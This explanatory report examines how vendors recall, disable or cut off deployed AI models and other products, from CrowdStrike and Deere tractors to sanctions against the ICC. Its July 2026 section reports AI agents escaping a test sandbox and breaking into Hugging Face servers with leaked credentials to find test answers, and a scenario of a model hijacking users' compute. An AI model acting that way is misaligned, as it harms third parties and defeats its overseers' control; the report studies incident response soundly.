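CrowdStrike normally released new versions of its program in a safer way, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It skipped these stages for the detection rules because they had to keep up with new attacks. A vendor that has just found a dangerous defect in a model would feel the same pressure to send the fix to everyone immediately.

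After the failure, CrowdStrike promised to release its rules in stages too, starting with a small group, and to let customers choose when and where to install them. But staging slows a recall. If a hospital model misreports drug doses and the vendor spreads the correction over three days, some patients remain at risk until the third day. Returning to an earlier version partly solves this, since it needs less testing than new software.

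A bad update is less hazardous for a hosted model, because the vendor can usually reverse it on its own servers. CrowdStrike's update, by contrast, disabled the computers that needed the repair.

### Copies and rival models

A recall is much weaker if people can get the same capability elsewhere, for example from an open-weight model or stolen weights beyond the vendor's reach. The appendix to *Deployment Corrections* partly addresses this by arguing that most large-scale use of AI runs in big data centres, so a cloud company could identify a harmful deployment and shut it down even if the developer couldn't. This wouldn't catch someone running a small model on their own machine, but many such users are harmless, and running many copies of a model generally takes more hardware than running one.

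Copies can also weaken the controls on a hosted model. In one of the framework's scenarios, people use a company's leaked model to devise attacks on the filters of a more capable hosted model. The hosted model's vendor would like to keep serving a few trusted customers, but it shuts everyone out because attackers with the leaked model might break into those customers' accounts.

Rival vendors are another source of similar capabilities. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, raised this objection during the June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, he points to tests in which a rival model came close to an earlier Mythos model at simulated cyberattacks. He argues that withdrawing one company's model in these conditions can provide "friction and time" but not safety.

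How strong this objection is depends on the danger. Criminals who use a model to break into computers can switch to a rival that works nearly as well. But if the model itself is defective, rivals make a recall easier. A hospital whose model misreports doses can move to another company's model if it has prepared for the change, and its patients are safer as soon as the defective model stops.

Even when criminals can switch to another model, the delay may be useful if defenders use it to repair software. Krikorian replies that a shutdown takes the model away from defenders too. Firefox's team had used an early version of Mythos to find and fix 271 bugs in a single release. A vendor could reduce this loss by withdrawing the model from the public while letting vetted security teams keep their access.

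### What a switch could have done in July 2026

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. OpenAI was measuring how well they could exploit software weaknesses. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. They worked as agents in a sandbox cut off from the internet, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its public products.

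According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internal server that supplied them with software, and reached the internet on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers by exploiting flaws in its systems and using passwords and other credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

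An off switch for deployed models would not have stopped any of this. The research model had no customers whose access OpenAI could withdraw. Shutting off GPT-5.6 Sol for the public would have interrupted users' work without stopping the test. OpenAI needed to stop its own test runs, which it could already do.

OpenAI had also received warnings. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced this to the same type of test, and the people on call said there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after heavy activity by the agents had crashed the software server, OpenAI took the server offline and found that the agents had gained administrator privileges. It fixed the flaws it knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, the agents reached the internet through a different flaw.

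OpenAI next received an alert on 19 July, eleven days after the escape. By then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and halted the tests. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models, but six days later it found one more version still running. The 35-second halt that OpenAI announced in November would have shortened only the end of this sequence. The accompanying monitoring might have helped more if it had led someone to act in June.

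OpenAI could pause a model when it decided to. The day before it disclosed the Hugging Face incident, it described pausing a pre-release model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

If a customer's agents did something similar, the vendor could use a switch on deployed models to suspend that customer or block cyberattack requests from everyone. The customer's agents might also be less likely to attack. After the incident, OpenAI found that running the models with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

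A vendor's restrictions can hinder defence against a cyberattack. When Hugging Face was defending itself, its security team first tried a commercial laboratory's model, but the safeguards meant to prevent cyberattacks obstructed the work because they failed to distinguish someone analysing an attack from someone planning one. The team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, Fortune (2026) reported.

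### Who notices first

In the July incident, the victim noticed the attack before the vendor did, which counts against the claim that the vendor is well placed to act. A vendor does have some advantages. It can compare complaints from thousands of customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, while a single hospital might see one strange answer and take it for bad luck. The vendor can also retrain the model.

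But a vendor may see less than it appears to. Tesla's cars send data over the mobile network, yet NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received crash data only when an airbag or similar device had deployed. Airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that US police record. An AI vendor has a comparable gap. It may see the text that passes through its servers, but a pharmacist on the ward is more likely to notice a wrong dose.

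So the premise holds better for carrying out a recall than for discovering that one is necessary. Vendors can partly make up for this by giving users, auditors and researchers channels for reporting problems, as *Deployment Corrections* recommends. The paper also cites the Andon cord, which any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to pause the line. An AI equivalent might let certain deployers trigger an urgent review, but if it shut the model down for everyone, any one of them could disrupt all the others.

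### A graduated response

*Deployment Corrections*, a paper by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, describes a graduated response to dangerous deployed models. It adapts cybersecurity incident response and takes much of its list of measures from earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues. The measures range from limits on use to a full shutdown, and a developer can combine them. The milder ones let the developer act before it is sure that a shutdown is justified.

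The process has four stages. In the first, preparation, the developer identifies the main threats and decides what evidence will trigger which response and who may order it. For example, if there were evidence that someone was using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, the developer would keep the model available only to safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation until it had fixed the problem.

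In the second stage, monitoring, the developer tests the deployed model regularly and separates real incidents from false alarms. In the third, execution, it contains the danger, warns the authorities and other companies where necessary, and moves customers to their fallbacks. Disabling an account may contain an incident, but it doesn't repair the model, and it comes too late if the user has already circulated a pathogen's design. In the last stage, recovery, the developer fixes and retests the model, ideally with outsiders, before restoring the service. It also investigates why its earlier checks missed the problem.

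In one scenario, a model begins hijacking other users' requests in the middle of the night to get more computing power for its own task. When users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic rule closes the service to everyone except a small group of essential customers. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team consults the plan and orders a full shutdown without waiting for approval. OpenAI's on-call staff faced a less dramatic version of this decision in June 2026 and let the test continue. Letting staff act at night without approval helps little if they don't recognise the emergency.

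Under the framework, customers would also prepare for a shutdown. A hospital and its vendor would agree in advance what would replace the model, whether an older model, conventional software or people working by hand. Their contract would require the hospital to keep this fallback ready and would protect the vendor when it made a justified correction. During an incident, the vendor would contact safety-critical customers before others.

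These arrangements can fail if a customer neglects its fallback or an older model shares the defect. Even a milder measure, such as shortening the text a model can accept, would break any application that relied on longer inputs. For some uses, such as decisions about launching nuclear weapons, the framework suggests that it may be safer to limit AI's role from the start than to depend on a fallback. Congress has since taken up the idea of a scale of responses. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, describes a bill that would let officials order anything from throttling to shutdown.

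### Reluctance and false alarms

Companies have withdrawn models quickly when few people depended on them. *Deployment Corrections* notes that Microsoft took down its abusive chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, which made up facts, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many businesses to build on it. Once a model is part of thousands of other products, withdrawing it costs the vendor far more, and customers may leave for a less cautious rival.

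OpenAI corrected GPT-4o within days, but it was replacing one version with another and kept its customers. Tesla faced a harder choice, because an effective remedy might have made Autopilot less attractive. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Tesla "tried to do the least possible remedy", and he thought the recall was meant to pacify the regulator. NHTSA's tests lend some support to his criticism but don't show what Tesla intended.

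The framework would make recalling a model less costly for vendors and failing to act more costly. Contracts could exempt emergency corrections from promises about service availability, so that the vendor isn't under pressure to restore a dangerous model. Governments could penalise companies that fail to act. AI companies could also pool some of their losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs, with rules to stop members from claiming without contributing. But insurance might also reduce what a company loses from a careless release, unless companies with poor records had to pay more.

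A vendor that sets its triggers too low interrupts customers needlessly, and its staff may begin to ignore alarms. *Deployment Corrections* therefore recommends a low threshold for gentle measures, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for a shutdown. This makes it easier for a reluctant vendor to act early, but it also makes overuse harder to detect. A full shutdown makes the news, but if a vendor quietly lowers a hospital's usage limit, the hospital may notice only that its software has become slow.

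## Remote disablement of consumer products and farm machines

Manufacturers were disabling products remotely long before anyone sold access to a large language model, so there is some history of what buyers get when this happens. In the consumer cases below, the maker acted for legal, commercial or financial reasons, and no buyer would have been in danger if the product had kept working. The farm cases also raise the question of who should control a machine after the maker has sold it.

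### Orwell's novels on the Kindle

In July 2009, owners of Amazon's Kindle e-reader found that George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* had disappeared from their libraries. Amazon emailed them a refund at about the same time, according to eWeek's *Amazon CEO Bezos Apologizes for Orwell Deletion from Kindle* (2009). The seller, MobileReference, had uploaded the books to Amazon's store without owning the rights. After the rights holder complained, Amazon stopped selling the books and then used Whispernet, the Kindle's wireless network, to delete the copies customers had already bought, Gizmodo reported. In *Pirated copies of Orwell books pulled from Kindle* (Italie, 2009), an Amazon spokesman said the seller had used a self-service system for adding books to the catalogue.

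Amazon had a good reason to stop selling the books, but that didn't oblige it to delete the copies it had already sold. EFF, an American digital-rights group, argued that copyright law did not require the deletions. It blamed an arrangement in which one company sells both the books and the reading device and can delete the books remotely. A bookshop that had sold pirated paperbacks could only have asked customers to return them.

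The refund also covered only part of the loss. Justin Gawronski, a 17-year-old student, had bought *1984* for a summer homework assignment, and getting his money back did not help him finish the assignment. He brought a class action against Amazon (Geist, 2009, *Amazon Hit With Class Action Lawsuit Over Kindle Deletion*).

Amazon soon conceded that it had handled the matter badly. *Amazon explains Orwellian deletion* (Braverman, 2009) quotes the company saying that it was changing its systems, and its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, apologised a week after the deletions. In September, following a public row, Amazon offered to restore the book or pay $30 instead, according to *Amazon Offers Refund for Deleted Copies of Orwell Novels* (Eddy, 2009). Customers had by then been without the book for about seven weeks.

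### The Revolv hub

Revolv sold a $299 "smart home" hub from about September 2013. It let people control their lights, locks and thermostats from one phone app, partly through a cloud service that Revolv ran. In October 2014, Nest, a maker of home devices that Google had bought earlier that year, took over Revolv and stopped selling the hub. In late February 2016, Nest announced that the hub and the app would stop working on 15 May, because it was going to turn off the servers that the hub needed.

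Nest gave notice in the app and on Revolv's website, and few outsiders noticed. On 4 April Arlo Gilbert, a customer who used his hub to run his lights and sound system, attacked the decision in an online post. Nest told Fortune (2016) that owners had received 75 days' notice and that it would settle compensation case by case. *FTC's Revolv investigation* reports that Nest was offering full refunds within a couple of weeks, and that Revolv had sold the hub with a "lifetime subscription".

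The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, looked into the shutdown. In a letter to Nest, Engle (2016), an associate director at the agency, explained why it might have been illegal. She wrote that reasonable consumers would not expect Nest itself to make their hubs unusable, and could not reasonably have avoided the loss. She cited an earlier case in which the FTC held that Orkin, a pest-control company, had acted unfairly when it promised customers a lifetime guarantee for a fixed annual fee and then raised the fee.

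Even so, the FTC closed the Revolv case without acting, partly because few hubs had been sold and buyers were offered refunds. It stressed that closing the case did not mean Nest had obeyed the law. The letter is therefore some support for the view that a seller who disables a working product owes its buyers a refund. But it set no binding rule, and it is weaker support for customers of a small company, because the FTC counted low sales as a reason not to act. The hubs stopped working on 19 June, five weeks later than announced.

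### When Moxie's maker failed

Customers are unlikely to get refunds from a company that has no money. In December 2024 Embodied, the maker of a talking robot for children called Moxie, announced that it was closing. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that the company expected every robot to stop working, probably within days. Parents had paid several hundred dollars for each one. Embodied ended refunds, repairs and warranties, and customers paying in instalments still had to pay, according to AppleInsider. The company provided a letter to help parents explain the loss to their children.

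Moxie was closer to a hosted AI model than the Kindle or the hub was, because the language models that produced its speech ran in the cloud. HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug Forcing Children To Deal With Loss* explained that KidFilter, the software that kept its conversations suitable for children, ran there too. Without the servers, the robot still had its motors, face and microphone, but it could not hold a conversation.

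After an angry response from parents, some of Embodied's former engineers wrote OpenMoxie, a program that lets a family run a replacement server on its own computer. It preserves basic features, including the robot's daily missions and reading activities. But the robot first needed an update to connect to the new server, and only Embodied's old servers could deliver it. In its letter to owners, *OpenMoxie Release*, Embodied urged them to install the update before those servers stopped. The servers shut down on 30 January 2025, and Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die* notes that robots without the update could not use OpenMoxie.

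The rescue depended on people who had no duty to attempt it and on servers that stayed online some weeks longer than expected. A hospital that relied on a small AI vendor would be in a similar position if the vendor collapsed, unless they had already agreed who would hold a working copy of the model and how the hospital would get it.

### GPT-4o, withdrawn twice

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. It had rolled back a flattering update to the same model that April. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that so many paying customers objected to the removal that OpenAI reversed it within 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI restored the model only for paying subscribers. Some of them had told OpenAI that they preferred GPT-4o's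 warmth and needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for the second time on 13 February 2026, with 15 days' notice. By then it had given newer models more personality and let users choose a friendlier style, and it said these changes allowed it to retire the old model. Users who still wanted GPT-4o could not keep using it in ChatGPT. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described people trying to recreate the model before the deadline.

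OpenAI gave developers more warning, about three months. In November 2025 it emailed those using one chat version of GPT-4o through its programming interface to say that access would end on 16 February. VentureBeat reported that other versions would remain available to developers, and that OpenAI had not yet set a date for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers got six extra days with the GPT-5 models the company was retiring from ChatGPT alongside GPT-4o.

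It makes sense to give developers longer notice, because they have to change and retest their software. But many ordinary subscribers had also built habits around the model, and they heard about its retirement more than two months after the developers heard about theirs. The small share of users who still chose GPT-4o shows little about how much each of them relied on it.

### Ownership and subscription

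Kindle, Revolv and Moxie customers had bought products, whereas a ChatGPT subscriber pays monthly for access to a service whose contents the company expects to keep changing. This gives the subscriber a weaker claim when a model is retired. The FTC's concern about Revolv depended on what a reasonable buyer would expect, and a reasonable subscriber probably expects old models to disappear eventually, especially if the contract reserves the right to retire them.

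Refunds are also less useful for a rented model. A Revolv owner got back $299 for a device that might have been two years old, while a subscriber who cancels saves next month's fee. Refunding Duke for one failed Scout search would not help a doctor who needed the answer. The loss has little to do with the price, and the customer mainly needs time and an alternative.

A manufacturer can sell a machine and keep control of its software. The Conversation describes this as power over devices that lasts long after the purchase. Deere, the American company behind John Deere tractors, told the US Copyright Office that farmers only license the software in their machines, according to Doctorow (2022) in *Podcasting "About Those Killswitched Ukrainian Tractors"*. A farmer who has paid several hundred thousand dollars for a combine harvester may therefore own the machine but not the software that starts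 it.

### The locked harvesters from Melitopol

Russian forces occupied the Ukrainian city of Melitopol in early March 2022. Over the following weeks, troops emptied Agrotek, a John Deere dealership there, according to CNN's original report, *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* (Fylyppov and Lister). They took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million, including combine harvesters worth $300,000 each. Some machines went to a nearby village, and others travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where GPS last placed them in the village of Zakhan Yurt. The thieves could not start the harvesters because someone had locked them remotely.

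Most of this account comes from one contact in Melitopol, whom CNN did not name for safety reasons, and DW attributed the story to that source. The contact spoke of locked harvesters, so it isn't certain that all 27 machines were disabled, although later accounts often imply it. It is also unclear who sent the command. Farm Equipment, a trade publication, attributed it to the dealer, but The Drive said the reports it had seen did not identify anyone.

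The reports also did not explain the mechanism well. *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* (2022) attributes the shutdown to "VIN-locking", named after the vehicle identification number. Doctorow explains that a VIN-lock stops a replacement part from working until somebody enters a signed code that ties the part to that vehicle. This doesn't by itself explain how anyone stopped a complete harvester from hundreds of miles away. Deere can control some functions of its machines wirelessly, and the shutdown command presumably used that connection.

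Doctorow calls the command a "self-destruct code", which probably overstates it, because someone with the right codes can usually release a lock. CNN's contact said that the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and that the thieves could still earn something by selling the machines for parts. CNN did not report whether the consultants succeeded.

There is a reasonable case that the lock did what it should. John Fulton, an agricultural engineer at Ohio State University, compared it to tracking down a stolen car and called it a benefit of the technology. The machines were the dealer's stock, so if the dealer did order the lock, the rightful holder was using it against thieves. The lock also worked where no Ukrainian court or police officer could reach the machines.

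Doctorow, a writer who campaigns against software locks, objected that anyone who could hack, pressure or persuade Deere could use the same command to stop a working farm's tractors. He had Russian hackers in mind, but he also named the US government. His newsletter, Pluralistic (2026), included the embedded systems in farm equipment among the American technology he wanted other countries to replace.

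Fulton doubted that hackers could do serious damage this way, because they would have to break into one of the big manufacturers and then attack slowly, farm by farm. With the first reason, he concedes most of Doctorow's point, since Doctorow worries about what happens when someone gets control of the manufacturer's systems. The second reason fails if an intruder could send one faulty update to every connected machine, as CrowdStrike accidentally did to Windows computers. A government with legal authority over Deere would not need to break in.

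The Melitopol case is good evidence that the control existed and worked across a border during a war. But it involved only a few harvesters from one dealer's yard, so it doesn't show that someone could stop a country's harvest this way. Nobody established how many machines someone could have locked at once, or how quickly farmers could have got them working again.

### Who may unlock a tractor

American farmers encountered Deere's software locks when their machines broke down. A modern tractor may need software to clear a fault code, accept a new electronic part, or restart after an emissions fault has forced it into a reduced-power "limp mode". Deere makes the only tools that can perform all these repairs, according to the FTC, and it gave the full version only to its authorised dealers. Farmers who needed such repairs had to wait for a dealer and pay the dealer's price, even when rain was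 approaching during harvest.

US copyright law made it risky to bypass the locks. The Copyright Office granted an exemption in 2015 that lets owners of farm vehicles do so for repairs, but campaigners considered it too narrow. Some American farmers bought cracked Deere software from Ukraine instead. Doctorow suggested that if the thieves in Chechnya ever started the stolen harvesters, they would probably use Ukrainian software too.

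In January 2025 the FTC and a group of states sued Deere for monopolising repairs. Deere called the case baseless and argued that it could not monopolise a service it did not directly provide, according to Raza (2026), in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*. The two sides settled on 8 July 2026. Deere admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to give owners and independent workshops the same repair tools as its dealers for ten years, on "fair and reasonable" terms. Ferguson (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, explains that Deere must take account of what farmers can afford, so that it can't price the tools out of their reach.

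The proposed order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), lists 27 functions. One, which is directly relevant to Melitopol, requires Deere to let owners disable and reset "any electronic lock, immobilizer, or security-related function" when a repair requires it. Another checks that the person using the tool is authorised to work on that particular machine. Together they suggest that an anti-theft lock need not leave the owner dependent on the manufacturer, since the check should block a thief but not the owner.

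If that check runs on Deere's servers, though, Deere still controls the outcome. The order reduces this problem by requiring Deere to provide, by 31 December 2026, tools that can diagnose and reprogram a machine offline. The order has two larger gaps. It covers only equipment owners, lessees and independent workshops in the United States, so it does not help a farmer in Ukraine. It also deals with repairs and does not forbid Deere from locking a machine.

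The order takes full legal effect only when the judge signs it, and the FTC still listed the case as pending in July 2026. Deere has agreed to comply in the meantime. Deere's $99 million settlement of a separate class action by farmers is also not final. Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026) lists the final fairness hearing for 19 January 2027.

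Opinions differ on how much farmers have won. The class settlement would return between 26% and 53% of what they were overcharged, a high share for such cases, according to an article quoted in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026). But the money would be split among more than 200,000 farmers, and 404 Media puts the average payment at about $395 after legal fees. Willie Cade, a repair campaigner, said this wouldn't pay for one dealer visit. Tsai also quotes a *Wired* report from September 2026 that only about a thousand people a day were using Deere's new repair tool, and that many customers didn't know it existed.

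### What a farmer can do that a hospital can't

A farm needs its combine most during a few weeks of harvest, and a hospital needs its record search most when a patient has just arrived, so the harm from a supplier's shutdown depends heavily on when it happens. Deere can also change how a tractor works after selling it, and an AI vendor can do the same with a model. In both cases the customer may have trained its staff and planned its work around the old version.

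The comparison with farm machines does not extend to repair. A farmer has the tractor itself, so a local mechanic with the right software can get it running again even if Deere objects. Duke has no copy of the model behind Scout, so it would have nothing to repair once the servers stopped, even if a court ordered the vendor to hand over every diagnostic tool it had. The nearest equivalent for a hosted model would be help with leaving the vendor, such as enough notice to test a rival and the right for customers to take their own records and settings with them.

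A customer-hosted model is more like a tractor, because the hospital owns the computer and holds the weights, though only under a licence and perhaps in encrypted form. A right to reset the lock would have a practical effect there, but it would also carry a risk that tractors mostly don't. A farmer who overrides a lock to fix a fuel sensor affects one machine, while a hospital that overrides a recall because it needs the model that night may go on giving wrong doses. An AI vendor therefore has a better safety reason than Deere to resist handing over the reset codes, but no better reason to conceal that they exist.

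### The Newag trains and hidden locks

In 2022 several regional trains in Poland would not start after an independent workshop, SPS, had serviced them. Newag, which built the trains, had competed for the maintenance contract and lost. The workshop found nothing wrong and eventually hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, to examine the software in the trains' control computers.

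In December 2023, three of the researchers presented their findings at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Hamburg. They said that some trains contained code that would disable them after they had stood for several days at GPS coordinates matching the workshops of Newag's competitors. They also reported a lock triggered by replacing a component, and an undocumented sequence of buttons in the driver's cab that released a locked train.

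Newag denied putting any such locks in its software. It accused the researchers of spreading falsehoods that helped a competitor, suggested that someone else might have tampered with the trains, and later took the researchers and SPS to court. The code can show that a lock existed and what would trigger it, but proving who wrote it requires other evidence, such as a reliable record of who installed each version and when.

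That dispute would have been much shorter if buyers had seen such a record, or if the contract had listed every condition under which a train could stop itself. Trains may have legitimate locks, for instance against theft or unsafe operation. An operator that knows about them can call the manufacturer when a train won't start. SPS knew of none, so it looked for a fault in its own work, and its customer had good reason to suspect one too.

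The researchers could examine the evidence because the computers were on the trains. Customers of a hosted model see only its answers and can't inspect the vendor's servers. If the vendor quietly switched a hospital to a weaker model, the hospital's engineers might spend weeks searching their own software for the cause of the worse answers.

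## Service cut-offs under sanctions and by the vendor's own decision

No law required Nest to switch off the Revolv hub, but sanctions can make it a crime for a vendor to keep serving a customer, even one that has paid in full and never misused the product. Other vendors have cut off customers by choice, because they objected to what the customer was doing or to who owned it. It can be hard to tell whether a cut-off was compelled or chosen, because the vendor usually decides how much the law requires.

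### From a sanctions list to a lost login

The United States imposes most of its sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The Act lets the president declare a national emergency over a threat from abroad, then freeze foreigners' property and forbid Americans to do business with them. The president issues an executive order that sets out who can be sanctioned, and officials can then add names, without a court's prior approval, to a list that the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes.

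American companies must stop serving anyone on the US sanctions list, unless an exception applies. In February 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14203 against the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and similar offences. Providing a service to a listed person is a crime under the order, punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to DAWN (2026), an advocacy group that is suing the government over it. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can also fine companies that break the rules unintentionally, and it pursues small cases. OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026) mentions a freight company that agreed to pay $175,015 after it helped to import one machine from a listed supplier and was slow to answer a subpoena, conduct that OFAC considered "non-egregious".

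Vendors therefore check their customers against the list, and when a name matches, their compliance staff decide what to shut off. This can be difficult because OFAC also treats a company as listed if listed people own 50% or more of it, even if the company itself isn't named. If a listed businessman owns 60% of a private hospital abroad that uses a tool like Scout, an American vendor has to cut the hospital off. If he owns 40%, the vendor may normally continue, but its lawyers might still advise against it, because the fee is modest and the vendor could face a penalty if the ownership records turned out to be wrong. Cutting off customers for reasons like this, when the law doesn't require it, is called over-compliance.

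To cut off a sanctioned customer from a hosted service, the vendor only has to revoke the customer's credential. If the customer is an organisation and only one employee is on the sanctions list, the vendor can disable that person's account or press the organisation to do it.

A licence from OFAC can allow a vendor to resume service. A specific licence covers one applicant, while a general licence covers anyone who meets its terms. OFAC's *General License No. 61*, for example, allowed Americans to supply telecommunications equipment, software and support to Venezuela, including to its government. It required any contract with the government to be under American law and excluded transactions involving companies under Chinese or Russian control. A licence does not require a vendor to resume service, so a vendor that finds the terms too complicated can stay away.

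### Who disconnected the prosecutor?

In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, then the ICC's chief prosecutor, over the court's arrest warrant for Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Quell (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *The Netherlands is bracing for potentially devastating US sanctions against the ICC*, that Khan lost access to his Microsoft email and his bank accounts and could no longer enter the United States. He moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Other court staff kept their Microsoft accounts.

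The only serious dispute is about who disconnected the official. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Microsoft had cancelled his email address. Microsoft objected, telling Danish media that it had been in touch with the court since February "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection" of the official, and had never suspended its services to the ICC. Heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, repeated that the company had not ended its services to the court. These denials don't settle who disconnected him, because a vendor can close one account while still serving the rest of the organisation.

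Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, went further before British MPs on 10 February 2026, saying that it was "the ICC's decision to terminate and respond to that sanction, not Microsoft's" (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The MP Martin Wrigley replied that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanction and so Khan was cut off. "We did," Milward answered, and added that the ICC can switch its own users on and off, just as Parliament's digital service can.

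Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that Microsoft later apologised to the committee and asked it to correct the record. Chavez notes that the correction followed reporting that Microsoft had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose its service entirely. If that reporting is right, the court's own administrators may well have disabled the account, but only because Microsoft had given them little choice. It is still unclear exactly what Microsoft told the court and whether American officials asked for more than the order required, although Milward said that Microsoft, the court and the US government had all been in discussions.

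The order covered Khan but not yet the court. A threat to withdraw everybody's email would therefore look like over-compliance, unless Microsoft's lawyers thought the company was serving Khan as long as the court let him use its Microsoft account. That is a plausible reading of a law that punishes any "service" to a listed person.

Khan could ask OFAC to remove him from the list, or challenge the sanctions in an American court, as three of the ICC's judges have done. Neither step would have restored his email in the meantime. The ICC's contract with Microsoft would not have helped much either, because the sanctions took precedence over it.

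### The court changes its software

News reports in October 2025 said that the ICC would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state. To prepare for further sanctions, the court had stopped using Microsoft's software by late September 2026, according to *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) from the Dutch news agency ANP. A day earlier, Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) had reported that it was Microsoft that ended the relationship. ANP's account fits better with the court's 2025 plans, but both could be partly true.

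Choosing European suppliers has not solved the court's problem. *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026), an article on the Russian technology news site CNews, says that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court because it feared American sanctions. The United States had not put the court on its sanctions list at that point. But the executive order also lets officials sanction foreigners who support the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis, so a Dutch supplier had some reason to worry. A small company that lost its bank account or the American software it uses might not survive long enough to win an appeal.

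The EU's Blocking Statute could help, because it forbids Europeans to comply with certain foreign sanctions and lets them sue for the damage those sanctions cause. It currently applies only to American measures on Cuba and Iran, DAWN notes, and the European Commission had not added the order against the ICC by 9 October 2026. If the Commission added it, a company like ProcoliX would break European law by dropping the court and risk American sanctions by continuing to serve it. The court would have a stronger legal claim, but cautious suppliers might never take it on as a customer.

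On 9 October the United States put the whole court on its sanctions list. Washington had already sanctioned 17 people or organisations under the same order, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), a sanctions specialist's blog. The same day, OFAC issued four general licences, including one for certain transactions related to telecommunications and enterprise software. The others covered pensions, some matters concerning detainees, and other "certain transactions". DAWN concludes that almost everything else is forbidden, including banking, insurance and salary processing.

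The licences were less strict on software than on banking, so the court might have kept its email if it had stayed with Microsoft. But it could not have known this in September, and OFAC can withdraw a general licence at any time. *US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the court and its supporters also face a six-month ultimatum. Given these risks, the court's preparations do not seem excessive.

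### A European sanction and an Indian refinery

Microsoft has also cut off a customer because of another government's sanctions. On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company in which Russia's Rosneft owns a 49.13% stake. Nayara runs about 6,600 filling stations and a refinery that produces up to 400,000 barrels a day. Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara within days, and employees lost their official email and the company data they needed for daily work. They used Rediff, an Indian email provider, to stay in touch.

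India had not sanctioned Nayara, and neither Nayara nor its vendor, Microsoft, was European. But EU sanctions bind companies incorporated in the EU, and other companies for any business they do there. Microsoft has large European subsidiaries, so it had reason to fear a European penalty over an Indian customer. Any government with authority over an important part of a vendor's business can put similar pressure on it to cut off a customer. A hospital that chose its AI vendor only by the vendor's home country could overlook this risk.

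Nayara argued that the sanctions did not require a suspension. It attributed the decision "solely" to Microsoft's own reading of EU law, according to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025). PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reported that Nayara also complained that it couldn't access its own data, even though it had paid for its licences in full. The complaint about data is strong even if the sanctions did require a suspension, because a vendor can stop service and still let the customer retrieve its files, unless the law forbids that too.

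Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for urgent temporary relief under India's arbitration law, and on 28 July the judge formally notified Microsoft of the case. Two days later, Nayara's lawyers told him that the services were back. Nayara afterwards said that the court had disposed of the petition in its favour, and WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) repeated this in its headline. But Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* reports that the judge let Nayara withdraw its petition because the services had already been restored, and left it free to return to court if the problem recurred. He did not rule on whether EU sanctions justified the suspension.

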